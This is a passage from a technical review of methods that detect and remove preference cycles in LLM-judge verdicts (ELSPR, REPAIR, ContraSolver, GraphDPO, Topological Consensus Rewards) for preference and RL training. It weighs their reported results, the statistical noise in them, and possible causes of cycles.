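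If a tournament is correct except for a single error that creates a cycle, the filter discards exactly three verdicts. The response that wrongly lost has one win too few, which ties it with the response just below it. The one that wrongly won has one too many, which ties it with the response just above it. The filter discards the correct verdicts on those two pairs of neighbors along with the false one. If the wrongly judged responses are only two places apart, all three responses in the circular triad tie, and the filter discards the three verdicts between them.

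ELSPR therefore always removes a lone false verdict that creates a cycle, but it also removes two correct ones. Exact cycle removal deletes only one verdict, but among five responses it removes the false one just 67% of the time, if all such errors are equally likely. ELSPR's approach makes sense when verdicts are easy to obtain and false labels are harmful. However, the correct verdicts it removes are all between neighbors in the ranking, so the student trains on fewer of the hardest pairs.

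Ties are also more likely than wins to be subject to the filter, because a tie's two opposing arrows always put its responses in the same component. The filter keeps a tie only if the two responses have equal win counts. In Yu and colleagues' graphs, a tie adds an incoming arrow to both responses, so a response that ties with every other member of its component has as high a win count as one that beats them all.

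Yu and colleagues tested the filter with prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. They used responses from 14 models for training and from seven others for testing. Qwen2.5-Max was the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B the student. The filter removed about 20% of the training data.

The share of test responses in cyclic components was 64.28% when the student was trained on all the data and 50.50% when it was trained on the filtered data. In the published version, Yu and colleagues also report a drop of 0.088 in structural entropy. Agreement with human raters changed much less, rising from 66.5% to 67.1%.

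Removing a random 20% of the data did not reduce non-transitivity as much as ELSPR did, so the improvement did not come from the smaller dataset alone. But a random cut is a weak control, because ELSPR removes many ties and close pairs, on which human annotators also agreed less often. A developer could remove such pairs more simply, for example by dropping the 20% on which the teacher was least confident. If that worked as well, developers would not need to look for cycles.

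### Reversing verdicts to fit a ranking

REPAIR uses a similar ranking but replaces the verdicts that disagree with it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, developed the method when judges such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 were current. It scores each response by its win-loss rate:

win-loss rate = (wins − losses) / number of comparisons

REPAIR then ranks the responses by this rate and derives new labels from the ranking, including labels for pairs the judge never compared. In the five-response example, the rates are 1, 0, 0, −½ and −½, so REPAIR and ELSPR produce the same ranking. Both keep seven verdicts and leave B against C and D against E without a winner. They differ only in that ELSPR drops the verdict E over B, while REPAIR corrects it to B over E.

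Adding labels is riskier when comparisons are sparse, because the win-loss rate ignores opponents' strength. Suppose a judge has compared D only with E, and B only with A and C. If D correctly beat E, and B correctly lost to both A and C, D has a rate of 1 and B has a rate of 0. REPAIR would then add the label D over B even if B is better, introducing an error into data that had none.

Liu, Guo and colleagues tested the method on human comparisons of summaries. They flipped 10% of the 14,800 training labels to simulate noise, which reduced the share of five-response subsets without a cycle from 98.4% to 87.6%. REPAIR raised this share to 100% by construction and expanded the dataset to 30,900 comparisons. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a judge on each version:

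| Training data | Agreement with people | Five-response subsets without a cycle | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% |
| Labels with 10% flipped | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% |
| REPAIR | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% |
| REPAIR plus negated questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% |

The negated questions ask which summary is worse. Training on them raised the share of cases in which the judge's "better" and "worse" answers were consistent from 60.8% to 87.9%.

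REPAIR's training set was twice as large as the noisy dataset, so Liu, Guo and colleagues repeated the test with a same-sized random sample of REPAIR's labels. The share of cycle-free subsets rose from 92.4% to 96.3%, but agreement with people fell from 71.3% to 69.1%. The researchers attribute the fall to information lost in the sampling.

Replacing the win-loss rate with Elo or Bradley-Terry made little difference. On the full dataset, agreement with people was 70.5% with win-loss rates, 71.4% with Elo and 71.2% with Bradley-Terry, compared with 71.3% for the noisy labels.

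Small differences in these results may be noise. In the main experiment, the judge trained on the noisy labels gave the same verdict in both orders 88.4% of the time. In the size-matched experiment, a judge trained on the same kind of data did so only 79.6% of the time. This gap is three times as large as REPAIR's improvement in the table. The experiments also didn't include a judge trained on the original labels, before the flipping, so they don't show how much of the damage REPAIR undid.

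### Why consistency improves more than agreement

ELSPR and REPAIR both made judges more consistent without making them agree much more with people. One reason is that a judge can be consistent and wrong. Liu, Guo and colleagues also measured several judges without fine-tuning them. On the coherence of summaries, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B had almost the same share of cycle-free subsets (95.1% and 94.8%), but Mistral-7B agreed with people on 63.6% of pairs and Gemma-2-9B on 73.8%.

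A teacher's random errors partly cancel out during training because they differ from prompt to prompt, so the student learns the pattern that most labels share. This may be why fine-tuning on labels with 10% flipped still raised agreement from 64.3% to 70.3%. Systematic errors, such as a preference for longer responses, do not cancel out, and they create few cycles for a filter to find. Cycle filtering therefore mainly removes the errors that do the least harm in a large dataset.

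A large fall in non-transitivity can come with a gain in accuracy of less than one point. Yu and colleagues' test had seven responses per prompt, or 21 pairs. In the extreme case where a judge's only mistake on a prompt is picking the worst response over the best, all seven responses end up in one cyclic component. Correcting that mistake in one prompt out of seven would lower the share of responses in cyclic components by 14.3 points, slightly more than ELSPR's 13.8, but would change only one verdict in 147, or 0.7%. A student that gives fewer ties can also look more transitive on Yu and colleagues' measure even if its other verdicts are no better.

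Consistency is still useful for algorithms that rely on it, such as merge sort, which assumes transitive verdicts and so ranks responses with far fewer comparisons than a full round robin. Liu, Guo and colleagues tested merge sort on search results from MS MARCO, with labels from GPT-3.5. REPAIR raised the judge's agreement with the reference labels only from 74.7% to 75.0%, but it raised the merge-sort ranking's correlation with the reference ranking from 0.581 to 0.610. When the judge compared each pair in both orders and averaged its probabilities, REPAIR raised the correlation from 0.603 to 0.626.

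### Training on the confident side of a cycle

ContraSolver, one of the baselines in Hu and colleagues' instruction-tuning experiment, treats cycles as a source of training data. Zhang, Yin and Wan (2024), in *ContraSolver*, designed it for self-alignment, in which a model generates responses, judges them itself and trains on its own verdicts. They weight each arrow by the model's confidence, averaged over both orders, and drop arrows below 51%. The algorithm then sorts the remaining verdicts:

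1. It builds a maximum spanning tree, which connects all the responses through the most confident verdicts without forming any loop.
2. It checks every other verdict against the arrows it has accepted so far. If a verdict would close a cycle, the algorithm marks it as contradictory and marks the other verdicts in that cycle as training pairs.
3. It goes through the remaining verdicts from most to least confident, skips any that the accepted arrows already imply, and accepts the first that adds something new. Then it returns to step 2, until no verdicts remain.

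Zhang and colleagues prove that a contradictory verdict always has lower confidence than the other verdicts in its cycle, and that reversing all the contradictory verdicts leaves an acyclic graph. If no two confidence values are equal, the developer can find the same contradictory verdicts more simply by going through all the verdicts from most to least confident and rejecting each one that would close a cycle with those already accepted. Voting theorists call this procedure "ranked pairs".

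The model then trains with DPO on the training pairs only, never on the contradictory verdicts in either direction. In the five-response example, suppose E over B is the least confident verdict. It closes a cycle with B over C and C over E, so those two verdicts could become the training pairs. At the start of DPO, when all pairs have equal weight, the two pushes on C cancel, leaving a push up on B and a push down on E, exactly as if the developer had reversed the false verdict. ContraSolver's effect is therefore close to that of reversal, even though it reverses no labels.

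ELSPR keeps every verdict that is not part of a cycle, whereas ContraSolver discards all of these. Before training, Llama-2-7B-chat's preferences contained cycles for 13.3% to 22.1% of prompts, depending on the task, so at least 77.9% of prompts gave ContraSolver no training pairs.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with two others that select the same number of pairs, one at random and one by highest confidence. They generated ten responses per prompt and removed duplicates and near-duplicates. The table shows how often the trained models responded harmlessly to harmful instructions from AdvBench, and how often they continued a film review positively, as instructed.

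| Training pairs | Llama-2-7B-chat: harmless | Llama-2-7B-chat: positive | Vicuna-7B: harmless | Vicuna-7B: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 52.7% | 7.9% | 60.2% |
| Random | 71.9% | 79.5% | 21.2% | 65.1% |
| Most confident | 86.0% | 80.3% | 21.4% | 66.5% |
| ContraSolver | 90.0% | 87.2% | 21.7% | 72.1% |

ContraSolver did best in every column, although its lead over random pairs was only half a point for Vicuna-7B on harmful requests. The harmlessness scores come from matching phrases in the answers, but human raters gave similar results on 100 of the requests. They judged 91% of Llama-2's answers harmless after ContraSolver and 86% after training on the most confident pairs. ContraSolver also beat both alternatives in GPT-4's comparisons on instruction following and summarization.

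The share of prompts with cycles fell in all eight combinations of model and task, for example from 30.6% to 18.9% for Vicuna-7B on safety prompts. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that resolving contradictions improved the models. But they measured the fall on the training prompts and don't report it for the other two selection methods, so any DPO training might have had the same effect. ContraSolver may also have done better because verdicts in cycles tend to involve responses of similar quality, from which a model can learn more than from pairs with an obvious winner.

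The method works only if the model's confidence reliably indicates which verdict is wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown this and that their method does not handle ties.

### Training on the whole graph

Once the graph is acyclic, the developer can split it into separate pairs or train on the graph as a whole. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, introduced GraphDPO for the second approach. For each response i that beats at least one other, the loss is

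loss of i = −s_i + log(e^(s_i) + Σ e^(s_j))

where s is the implicit reward from DPO and the sum runs over the responses that i beats. This is minus the logarithm of the probability of choosing i from a set that contains i and everything it beats. The total loss is the average over all such responses. With two responses and one verdict, it is the ordinary DPO loss.

Training with the graph loss distributes the pushes differently than training on separate pairs does. The table shows the pushes at the start of training on the nine correct verdicts that remain in the example after removing E over B. A positive value means that the push raises the response's probability. The values are unaveraged sums, so only the proportions within a row matter.

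| Loss | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate DPO pairs | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.50 |
| GraphDPO | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.13 | −0.37 | −1.03 |

Training on separate pairs pushes hardest on A, the best response, while GraphDPO pushes hardest on E, the worst. Liu, Sun and colleagues show that the downward pressure on a response grows with the number of responses that beat it, so it is important to clean the graph correctly. If the greedy heuristic had kept E over B and deleted B over C and B over D, B would have had no wins left, and GraphDPO would have pushed it down harder than any other response.

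The developer still has to remove cycles before training with the graph loss. In an isolated circular triad, each response beats exactly one other, so the graph loss is the same as the loss from three ordinary DPO pairs.

GraphDPO puts tied responses in a layer with no arrows between them, so they have no direct effect on one another. In the experiments, these layers came from automatic checks rather than an AI judge's verdicts, so the graphs could not contain cycles. New responses were sampled during training instead of taken from a stored dataset, although the same loss works for either. On the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH-500, a response was either right or wrong, which gave two layers. On the programming benchmark APPS, the share of tests that a program passed determined its layer. The models were 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, and all the methods in the table used eight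 responses per prompt.

| Method | What it trains on | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | group-relative advantages | 85.6% | 84.0% | 68.7% |
| DPO | best and worst response only | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
| SPIN | pairs from repeated self-play | 88.1% | 79.8% | 65.2% |
| PRO | strict ranking | 88.8% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| LiPO | strict ranking with weighted pairs | 89.7% | 85.4% | 69.0% |
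| MPO | preferred set against the rest | 90.0% | 84.5% | 67.7% |
| SWEPO | weighted groups | 91.3% | 85.0% | 67.4% |
| GraphDPO | layered graph | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |
| GraphDPO with a verified solution as top node | layered graph | 92.8% | 88.9% | 73.8% |

GraphDPO scored highest on all three benchmarks. Its lead over DPO does not show that a graph is better than separate pairs, because the DPO baseline used only one pair per prompt. A fairer test would have trained DPO on every pair with a winner.

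The comparison with PRO is more informative about ties. With only two responses per prompt, GraphDPO amounts to DPO that skips tied pairs, while PRO, which needs a strict ranking, also trains on those pairs with an arbitrary winner. In this setting, GraphDPO scored 88.8% on GSM8K and PRO scored 86.7%, though each was trained only once. This suggests that dropping pairs the judge has tied is better than picking their winners arbitrarily.

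Liu, Sun and colleagues also argue that deeper graphs help more. On APPS, GraphDPO's improvement over the untrained model was 16.8 points for prompts with two layers, 25.9 for three and 36.2 for four or more. But the last group had only 13 prompts. The two-layer group must also include prompts on which all eight programs tied, since the three groups cover all 400 prompts and only 47% had two or more layers. Such prompts may be too hard or too easy for the model to improve much.

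For uncertain verdicts, Liu, Sun and colleagues propose weights between 0 and 1 but do not test them. Each weight multiplies the beaten response's term inside the logarithm, which protects against a false verdict much less than multiplying the whole loss would. Suppose E's only win is a false verdict over B, and the developer gives it half weight. If the two rewards are level, the push against B falls from 0.50 to 0.33, compared with 0.25 if the weight multiplied the whole loss. The weight protects B least when the model has already learned that B is better. If B's reward is higher by 2, the push falls only from 0.88 to 0.79, compared with 0.44 if the weight multiplied the whole loss.

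## Using the cleaned graph as a reward in reinforcement learning

Online training has no stored dataset to clean, so cycle removal has to run inside the training loop. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described a method for this in *Taming the Judge* and called it Deconflicted Graph Rewards. They renamed it Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR) in *Voting with the Graph*, the later version of the same paper.

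### One training step

For each prompt, a training step runs as follows:

1. The policy samples a group of responses.
2. The judge compares every pair. A win adds an arrow to the preference graph, and a tie adds none.
3. TCR removes a small set of arrows that breaks every cycle.
4. Each response's score is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.
5. GRPO turns the scores into group-relative advantages.
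6. GRPO updates the policy. It caps how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference copy.

Only steps 3 and 4 belong to TCR, so a developer can combine it with other algorithms that compare responses within a group.

The table applies steps 3 to 5 to the five-response example, in which the judge wrongly picks E over B. Each cell gives the score, with the advantage in brackets.

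| Graph | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original verdicts | 4 (1.83) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | −2 (−0.91) | −2 (−0.91) |
| E over B removed | 4 (1.63) | 1 (0.41) | 0 (0) | −2 (−0.82) | −3 (−1.22) |
| E over B reversed, so all verdicts are correct | 4 (1.41) | 2 (0.71) | 0 (0) | −2 (−0.71) | −4 (−1.41) |
| B over C and B over D removed | 4 (1.75) | −2 (−0.88) | 1 (0.44) | −1 (−0.44) | −2 (−0.88) |

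Removing the false verdict breaks both ties. B, the second-best response, now gets a push upwards, and E gets a stronger push downwards than D. But removing a verdict affects the scores exactly as a tie would, so B ends up only halfway between its original score and the correct one.

The last row shows one mistake the greedy heuristic could make in this example. Training would then discourage B and E equally, which is worse than leaving the cycle alone.

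A lone circular triad is riskier still. Win rates would give its three responses advantages of zero. If TCR removes one of the three verdicts, the scores become 1, 0 and −1, and the advantages become 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Three responses that the judge ranked consistently would score 2, 0 and −2 but get the same advantages, because the scores are divided by their standard deviation. The policy would therefore be updated as strongly as it would be for a consistent ranking, even though the original graph didn't favor any of the three responses.

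### The training experiment

Liu and colleagues trained on 1,000 Chinese and English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Qwen3-32B was the judge. The policies were Qwen3-14B, which they trained with GRPO, and Qwen3-8B, which they trained with GSPO, a variant that computes the update for whole responses instead of single tokens. The main test was Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests on which GPT-4.1 judged the trained models' answers. *Voting with the Graph* gives these results, using five random seeds:

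| Reward | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Elo | 52.0 ± 1.1 |
| Win rate | 51.6 |
| Random removal | 51.6 |
| Random reversal | 51.0 |

The last two rows are ablations. The training code finds a cycle, picks one of its arrows at random, removes or reverses it, and repeats until no cycle is left. Liu and colleagues conclude from the low score for reversal that a wrongly reversed verdict does more harm than a removed one. That may be true, but they only tested reversing random verdicts, most of which were probably correct. A developer would instead consider reversing the verdicts that TCR selects, which they did not test.

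The two ablation scores, 51.6 and 51.0, are also the same in both versions of the paper. In *Taming the Judge*, every score is the highest a method reached at any point in two training runs. If the scores for random removal and reversal come from those runs, they are not comparable with averages over five seeds.

TCR beats the win rate by 1.3 points. Liu and colleagues report no significance tests, but we can make a rough one. If the ± figures are standard deviations across the five seeds, and the win rate has a similar one, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.7, which makes the lead 1.9 standard errors. Chance alone would then produce a gap at least that large about 10% of the time. If the ± figures are standard errors, the evidence is much weaker.

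### How much of the gain comes from removing cycles

HodgeRank is the best control for TCR because, when all pairs are compared, it gives the same advantages as wins minus losses, which is TCR's score without the removal step. Liu and colleagues enter a tie in HodgeRank as a difference of zero, which matches how TCR treats ties. The two methods therefore give identical advantages in every group without a cycle, and in groups with a cycle they differ only because TCR removes some verdicts.

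TCR beats HodgeRank by 0.4 points. By the same rough calculation, a 95% confidence interval for the effect of removing cycles runs from about −1.1 to 1.9 points, so the experiment is compatible with a useful gain, no gain or a small loss.

The win rate is probably not as good a control, because it seems to give no credit for ties. Liu and colleagues give no algorithm for this baseline but cite *Pref-GRPO*, and Wang and colleagues' formula there counts only wins. Under that formula, a response that ties every comparison gets a win rate of zero, the same as one that loses them all. If ties counted as half a win, the win rate would give the same advantages as HodgeRank, and the 0.9 points between the two would be pure run-to-run noise. That gap is more than two thirds of TCR's lead over the win rate.

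This changes the rewards in many groups. If the judge had declared B and E a tie in the example, counting wins alone would give 4, 2, 2, 1 and 0, leaving B level with C, whereas HodgeRank and TCR would put B ahead. On RewardBench 2, about 8% of comparisons ended in a tie. If ties were spread evenly at that rate, only one in ten groups of eight would have no ties. The 0.9-point gap and part of TCR's 1.3-point lead therefore reflect both noise and a real difference in how the methods count ties.

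A large effect from removing cycles would also be surprising, because most groups have no cycles and stay unchanged. With the prompt that gave the most cycles, Qwen3-32B produced them in 6.7% of four-response groups. If errors were independent and occurred at the same rate, about 39% of eight-response groups would contain a cycle. Even in groups with a cycle, TCR usually changes only a few scores. Yet in *Taming the Judge*, training with win rates raised Qwen3-14B's Arena-Hard score by only 2.4 points in total, from 49.0 to 51.4. A gain of 1.3 points from removing cycles would be more than half of that.

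### Other benchmarks, prompts, judges and group sizes

TCR also did well on other benchmarks. The table gives the peak scores from *Taming the Judge* on Arena-Hard, MT-Bench (two-turn conversations, averaged here over both turns) and WritingBench. "Individual scores" means the judge rated each response from 1 to 10, and "full ranking" means it ranked the whole group in one call.

| Reward | 14B: Arena-Hard | 14B: MT-Bench | 14B: WritingBench | 8B: Arena-Hard | 8B: MT-Bench | 8B: WritingBench |
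|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0 | 7.06 | 7.95 | 49.0 | 6.02 | 7.66 |
| Individual scores | 48.5 | 7.73 | 8.18 | 50.0 | 6.87 | 7.89 |
| Full ranking | 49.7 | 7.41 | 8.26 | 50.8 | 7.01 | 8.08 |
| Win rate | 51.4 | 7.44 | 8.40 | 51.8 | 6.78 | 8.37 |
| Elo | 51.8 | 7.37 | 8.39 | 51.1 | 7.01 | 8.20 |
| TCR | 52.7 | 7.78 | 8.42 | 52.3 | 7.12 | 8.32 |

TCR has the highest score in five of the six columns. Its largest advantage over the win rate is on MT-Bench, at about a third of a point for both models. But rating responses individually also beats the win rate there for both models, although it does worse on Arena-Hard and WritingBench. On WritingBench, TCR and the win rate are within 0.05 points of each other, and each leads for one model.

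The same paper tests four prompts for the judge, again with peak scores on Arena-Hard:

| Judge's prompt | Judge's accuracy | Cycle incidence rate | Win rate | Elo | TCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five weighted criteria, clear winner | 85.7% | 6.7% | 51.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 |
| Short prompt, clear winner | 84.2% | 6.3% | 51.2 | 50.8 | 52.7 |
| Four criteria, clear winner | 82.0% | 5.7% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.1 |
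| Four criteria, tie if in doubt | 76.8% | 2.3% | 51.4 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

TCR leads with every prompt, but the size of its lead follows no clear pattern. A lead that came from removing cycles should be largest in the first row, where cycles are most common, and one that came from counting ties better should be largest in the last. TCR leads the win rate by only 0.6 points in both rows. Liu and colleagues point out that the win rate's and Elo's results correlate negatively with the cycle incidence rate (−0.38 and −0.60), while TCR's do not, but with only four prompts, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 in size to be significant at the 5% level.

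A more accurate judge did not visibly improve the policy either. With all three rewards, the least accurate prompt gave a better policy than the most accurate one, which was right nine percentage points more often. If the experiment cannot detect the benefit of a judge that much more accurate, it is unlikely to reliably measure the benefit of removing a few verdicts.

The main Arena-Hard results for Qwen3-14B are also the best scores from the prompt test, although the paper says that the main results come from a single prompt. *Voting with the Graph* has the same inconsistency. With the prompt it names for its main results, the averages are 51.8 for TCR, 51.0 for Elo and 50.6 for the win rate. TCR then leads the win rate by 1.2 points, so picking each method's best prompt raised all the scores but hardly changed the comparison.

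Two more tests compare TCR only with the win rate. Across three judges, TCR led by 1.3 points on average, and by 2.27 with the weakest judge, Qwen3-14B. TCR's scores also varied less between judges, by 0.7 points compared with 2.47 for the win rate. These results fit the idea that cleaning matters most when the judge makes many errors. With groups of four to seven responses, TCR led at every size, and both methods did best with six.

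Noise alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent lead. TCR is probably better than a win rate that gives no credit for ties. But none of these tests includes HodgeRank or a win rate that gives half credit for ties, so they don't show that removing cycles is the reason.

Two more baselines in *Voting with the Graph* are hard to interpret. The printed algorithm for Rank Centrality moves its random walk from winners to losers, so the worst response would get the highest reward. The algorithm for the Plackett-Luce model, which is the same as the Bradley-Terry model for pairs, takes the logarithm of zero when a response has no wins. The code may differ from the printed algorithms.

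### The cost of comparing every pair

TCR needs a verdict on every pair, so running the judge uses the most resources. With eight responses per prompt (28 pairs), one pass through 1,000 prompts takes 28,000 calls, or 56,000 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Rating each response individually takes 8,000 calls.

Training time can increase even more than the number of calls. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports, with eight responses per prompt and a 72-billion-parameter judge. Training took 11.5 hours with individual ratings and 88.6 hours with all pairs, which is 7.7 times as long for 3.5 times as many calls. The number of calls is only a rough guide to training time. A knockout tournament with seven calls per prompt took 59.7 hours, perhaps because each round has to wait for the one before.

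Developers have tried several ways to make fewer comparisons:

- **A common opponent.** *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes picking one response at random and comparing all the others with it in both orders.
- **A circle.** In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the judge compares each response only with the next one, and the last with the first. Each response appears once in each position, so a constant preference for one position affects all of them equally.
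- **A knockout.** Yang and colleagues pair the responses at random, give each winner a point and let it advance. They repeat the tournament several times and add up the points.
- **A seeded knockout.** Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, first compare all the responses with one that the policy generated without random sampling. They use the results to keep strong responses apart in the early rounds of a knockout.
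- **Swiss rounds.** Each round pairs responses with similar records, and nobody is eliminated. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses five such rounds for eight attempts at a programming task, then fits a Bradley-Terry model with a penalty on large strengths, which keeps the scores finite.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared five formats by training Qwen3-8B to plan trips. The last column of the table shows how often the trained model's plans beat reference plans from stronger models. Before this training, the model's plans won 16.4% of the time. The judge compared every pair in both orders, so the number of calls is twice the number of comparisons.

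| Format | Comparisons for eight responses | Can the verdicts form a cycle? | Success in *ArenaRL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | yes | 32.9% |
| Five Swiss rounds | 20 | yes | not tested |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | yes | 32.5% |
| Double elimination | 14 | yes | 30.2% |
| Three Swiss rounds | 12 | yes | 28.3% |
| Circle | 8 | only if all eight point the same way around | not tested |
| Common opponent | 7 | no | 27.8% |
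| One knockout | 7 | no | not tested |

A knockout cannot produce a cycle because each response loses at most once and the winner never loses. The judge may be just as inconsistent as before, but the format skips the comparisons that would reveal it. Formats with fewer comparisons therefore leave TCR little or nothing to remove, and they also leave fewer correct verdicts to outvote a wrong one. In a knockout, one false verdict in the first round can tie the best response with the worst.

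The seeded knockout used half as many calls as comparing all pairs and came within 0.4 points of it. This does not establish that the two are equally good, because the test had 250 prompts and each percentage therefore has a standard error of roughly 3 points. The two methods also differed more on individual tasks than on average. Comparing all pairs was 6.4 points better at planning routes, while the seeded knockout was 3.6 points better at finding nearby places.

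NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) keeps most of the recipe from *Nemotron 3 Nano* but compares every pair of responses, rather than only neighbors in a circle, to obtain a high-quality training signal.

### Do tournament rewards support TCR's gain?

*Tournament-GRPO* and *ArenaRL* both compare ways of turning verdicts into rewards, but neither includes a run with cycle removal, so neither directly tests TCR's gain. *ArenaRL* does report a much larger gain from using pairwise rewards instead of individual ratings. Its final model beat the reference trip plans 41.8% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the same model trained with GRPO on individual ratings, which was no better than before that training. But the judge for the pairwise rewards also saw the model's reasoning and tool use, while the judge for the individual ratings saw only the final answer, so some of the improvement may come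 from that extra information.

The results in *Tournament-GRPO* are mainly useful as a warning about noise. After the first pass through the training data, the model trained by comparing all pairs scored 46.3 on a benchmark of research reports, while the one trained with three repeated knockouts scored 52.3 with a quarter fewer calls. After the second pass, all pairs led by 50.6 to 47.8. Adding a fourth knockout lowered the score by six points after the first pass and raised it by seven after the second, although it should only make the rewards more precise.

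Yang and colleagues report single training runs and emphasize the best of ten tournament settings. The ten settings averaged 47.1 after the first pass and 51.8 after the second, each about one point above comparing all pairs. If single runs can differ by this much, confirming a one-point gain requires many seeds.

### Training the judge to avoid contradictions

Some methods change the judge instead of cleaning its verdicts. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) trains a pairwise reward model to give the same verdict whichever response comes first. If this works well enough, the developer can query the model once per pair instead of twice.

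*SERL* (2025) trains one model both to write responses and to judge them. The reward for writing a response is its win rate, and the model is rewarded for a verdict when the winner it picked also ranks higher in the group's overall ranking. In the five-response example, B has two wins and E has one, so the verdict E over B would get no reward, and the model would become less likely to repeat such mistakes.

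Like cycle removal, this reward cannot correct a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer responses. *SERL* addresses length bias separately by counting only comparisons between responses of similar length and favoring shorter winners.

*IRPM* (2026) avoids the computation that pairwise comparisons require during reinforcement learning. The method uses pairwise data only to train a judge, which then rates each response individually. These ratings cannot form a cycle, so the judge will rank the responses even if they have no single order of quality.

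## Do cycles mark noise or responses without a common order?

Breaking a cycle corrects the judge only if one of the verdicts in it is wrong. Liu and colleagues assume that cycles come mainly from random errors. But they acknowledge that when responses are judged on several criteria, correct verdicts can also form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, and that their method may then delete valid verdicts.

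### Four possible causes

The simplest cause of a cycle is random error on responses of almost equal quality. If three responses are so close that the judge in effect picks the winner of each pair at random, the three verdicts form a cycle with probability 1/4.

A judge may also have to choose between incomparable responses, where neither is better but they aren't equally good either. Suppose response A to a medical question is short and exact, while B is longer and more reassuring. If the two were equally good, correcting a typo in A would make it better than B. If they are incomparable, the corrected version, A+, is better than A but still not better than B. A judge that must always name a winner might then pick A over B and B over A+, which forms a cycle with the correct verdict of A+ over A. If the judge decides both incomparable pairs by coin flip, a cycle appears one time in four, as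 often as with three equal responses, so the frequency of cycles can't distinguish incomparable responses from equal ones.

Cycles can also come from combining several criteria. Yu and colleagues use the case of responses that differ in rigor, vividness and richness. Suppose three responses rank as follows:

| Place | Rigor | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
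| Worst | C | A | B |

A judge that picks whichever response is better on more criteria prefers A to B (on rigor and richness), B to C (on rigor and vividness) and C to A (on vividness and richness). All three verdicts follow from the same rule, so none of them is a mistake.

The cycle arises because the judge prefers whichever response wins on more criteria. If the judge instead gave each response points on every criterion and added them up with fixed weights, each response would have a total, and totals cannot form a cycle. If the rankings on three criteria were unrelated, counting wins would make one triad in 18 (5.6%) circular. Real criteria usually agree more than that, which lowers the rate, but most recent studies found only about 1–4% of triads to be circular, so counting wins could be enough to explain them.

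Finally, the context of a comparison can change the verdict. Position bias is the best-known example, but the other response is also part of the context. For instance, a judge may give brevity more weight when one of the responses rambles.

### What each cause predicts

| Cause | If the developer asks the judge again | If the judge rates each criterion separately | If other judges or people compare the responses |
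|---|---|---|---|
| Random error on close responses | verdicts change, and the same cycle rarely returns | verdicts on each criterion are noisy too | they disagree without a pattern |
| Forced choice between incomparable responses | verdicts change if the judge picks arbitrarily | clear orders that conflict with one another | they disagree according to what they value |
| Majority of criteria | the same cycle returns | clear orders, and counting them restores the cycle | those who count the same criteria find the same cycle |
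| Position bias | the same cycle returns until the order of presentation changes | position can still affect every verdict | those with a different bias find a different cycle or none |

Asking the judge again is the easiest of these tests to run, and random error would limit how often a cycle returns. Suppose three responses have a true order and the judge's errors are independent. Suppose also that the judge is right at least half the time on every pair, and is at least as accurate on the best against the worst as on the two neighboring pairs. Then a particular cycle returns in a new run at most 25% of the time, and the chance that it returns in at least four of five new runs is at most 1 in 64. Such a result would be strong evidence that the cycle is not random.

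The new runs have to differ in some way, though. At a sampling temperature of zero, a model always picks its most probable next token, so it will usually repeat its verdicts regardless of what caused the cycle. The developer has to sample at a higher temperature, swap the order in which the two responses are shown, or reword the prompt.

Judging criteria separately is the better test for incomparability. If A wins clearly on exactness and B wins clearly on reassurance, an overall tie doesn't suggest that they are nearly equal. The developer can also repeat the comparison with a slightly improved copy of A, which should win more often than A did if A and B are nearly equal, but should do about the same if they are incomparable.

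The low score for reversing random verdicts fits more than one explanation of cycles equally well. Liu and colleagues take it as confirmation that cycles come from uncertainty rather than from firm but mistaken preferences. But reversing a random verdict would also do harm in a stable cycle, where every verdict follows from the judge's criteria. The difference between the scores for reversing and removing random verdicts was also smaller than the spread between training runs.

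The prompt in their main experiments lists five criteria with weights from 30% down to 10%. A judge that compared responses by their weighted total scores would produce no cycles. Yet Qwen3-32B's cycle incidence rate was 6.7% with this prompt and 6.3% with a short prompt that gives no weights. Either something other than the weighing of criteria caused the cycles, or the judge did not apply the weights when it had to answer without reasoning first.

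### Disagreement among people

Yu and colleagues checked with human annotators whether their filter, ELSPR, removes the right pairs. Agreement among the annotators was 34.4% on the discarded pairs and 52.6% on the kept pairs. Agreement between the model and people was 51.2% on the discarded pairs and 80.6% on the kept pairs. They conclude that much of the non-transitivity comes from ambiguous, low-quality data.

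The discarded pairs are clearly harder, but this does not show why. Suppose each annotator picks response A with probability q. Two annotators then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

which is 58% if q is 70%. Perhaps A is slightly better and every annotator misses this 30% of the time. Or perhaps the responses are incomparable, and 70% of annotators always prefer what A offers while 30% always prefer what B offers. Agreement between annotators is 58% in both cases. To separate them, Yu and colleagues would have to ask the same people twice. Annotators who make random errors would agree with their own earlier verdicts only 58% of the time, while annotators with fixed but different values would always do so.

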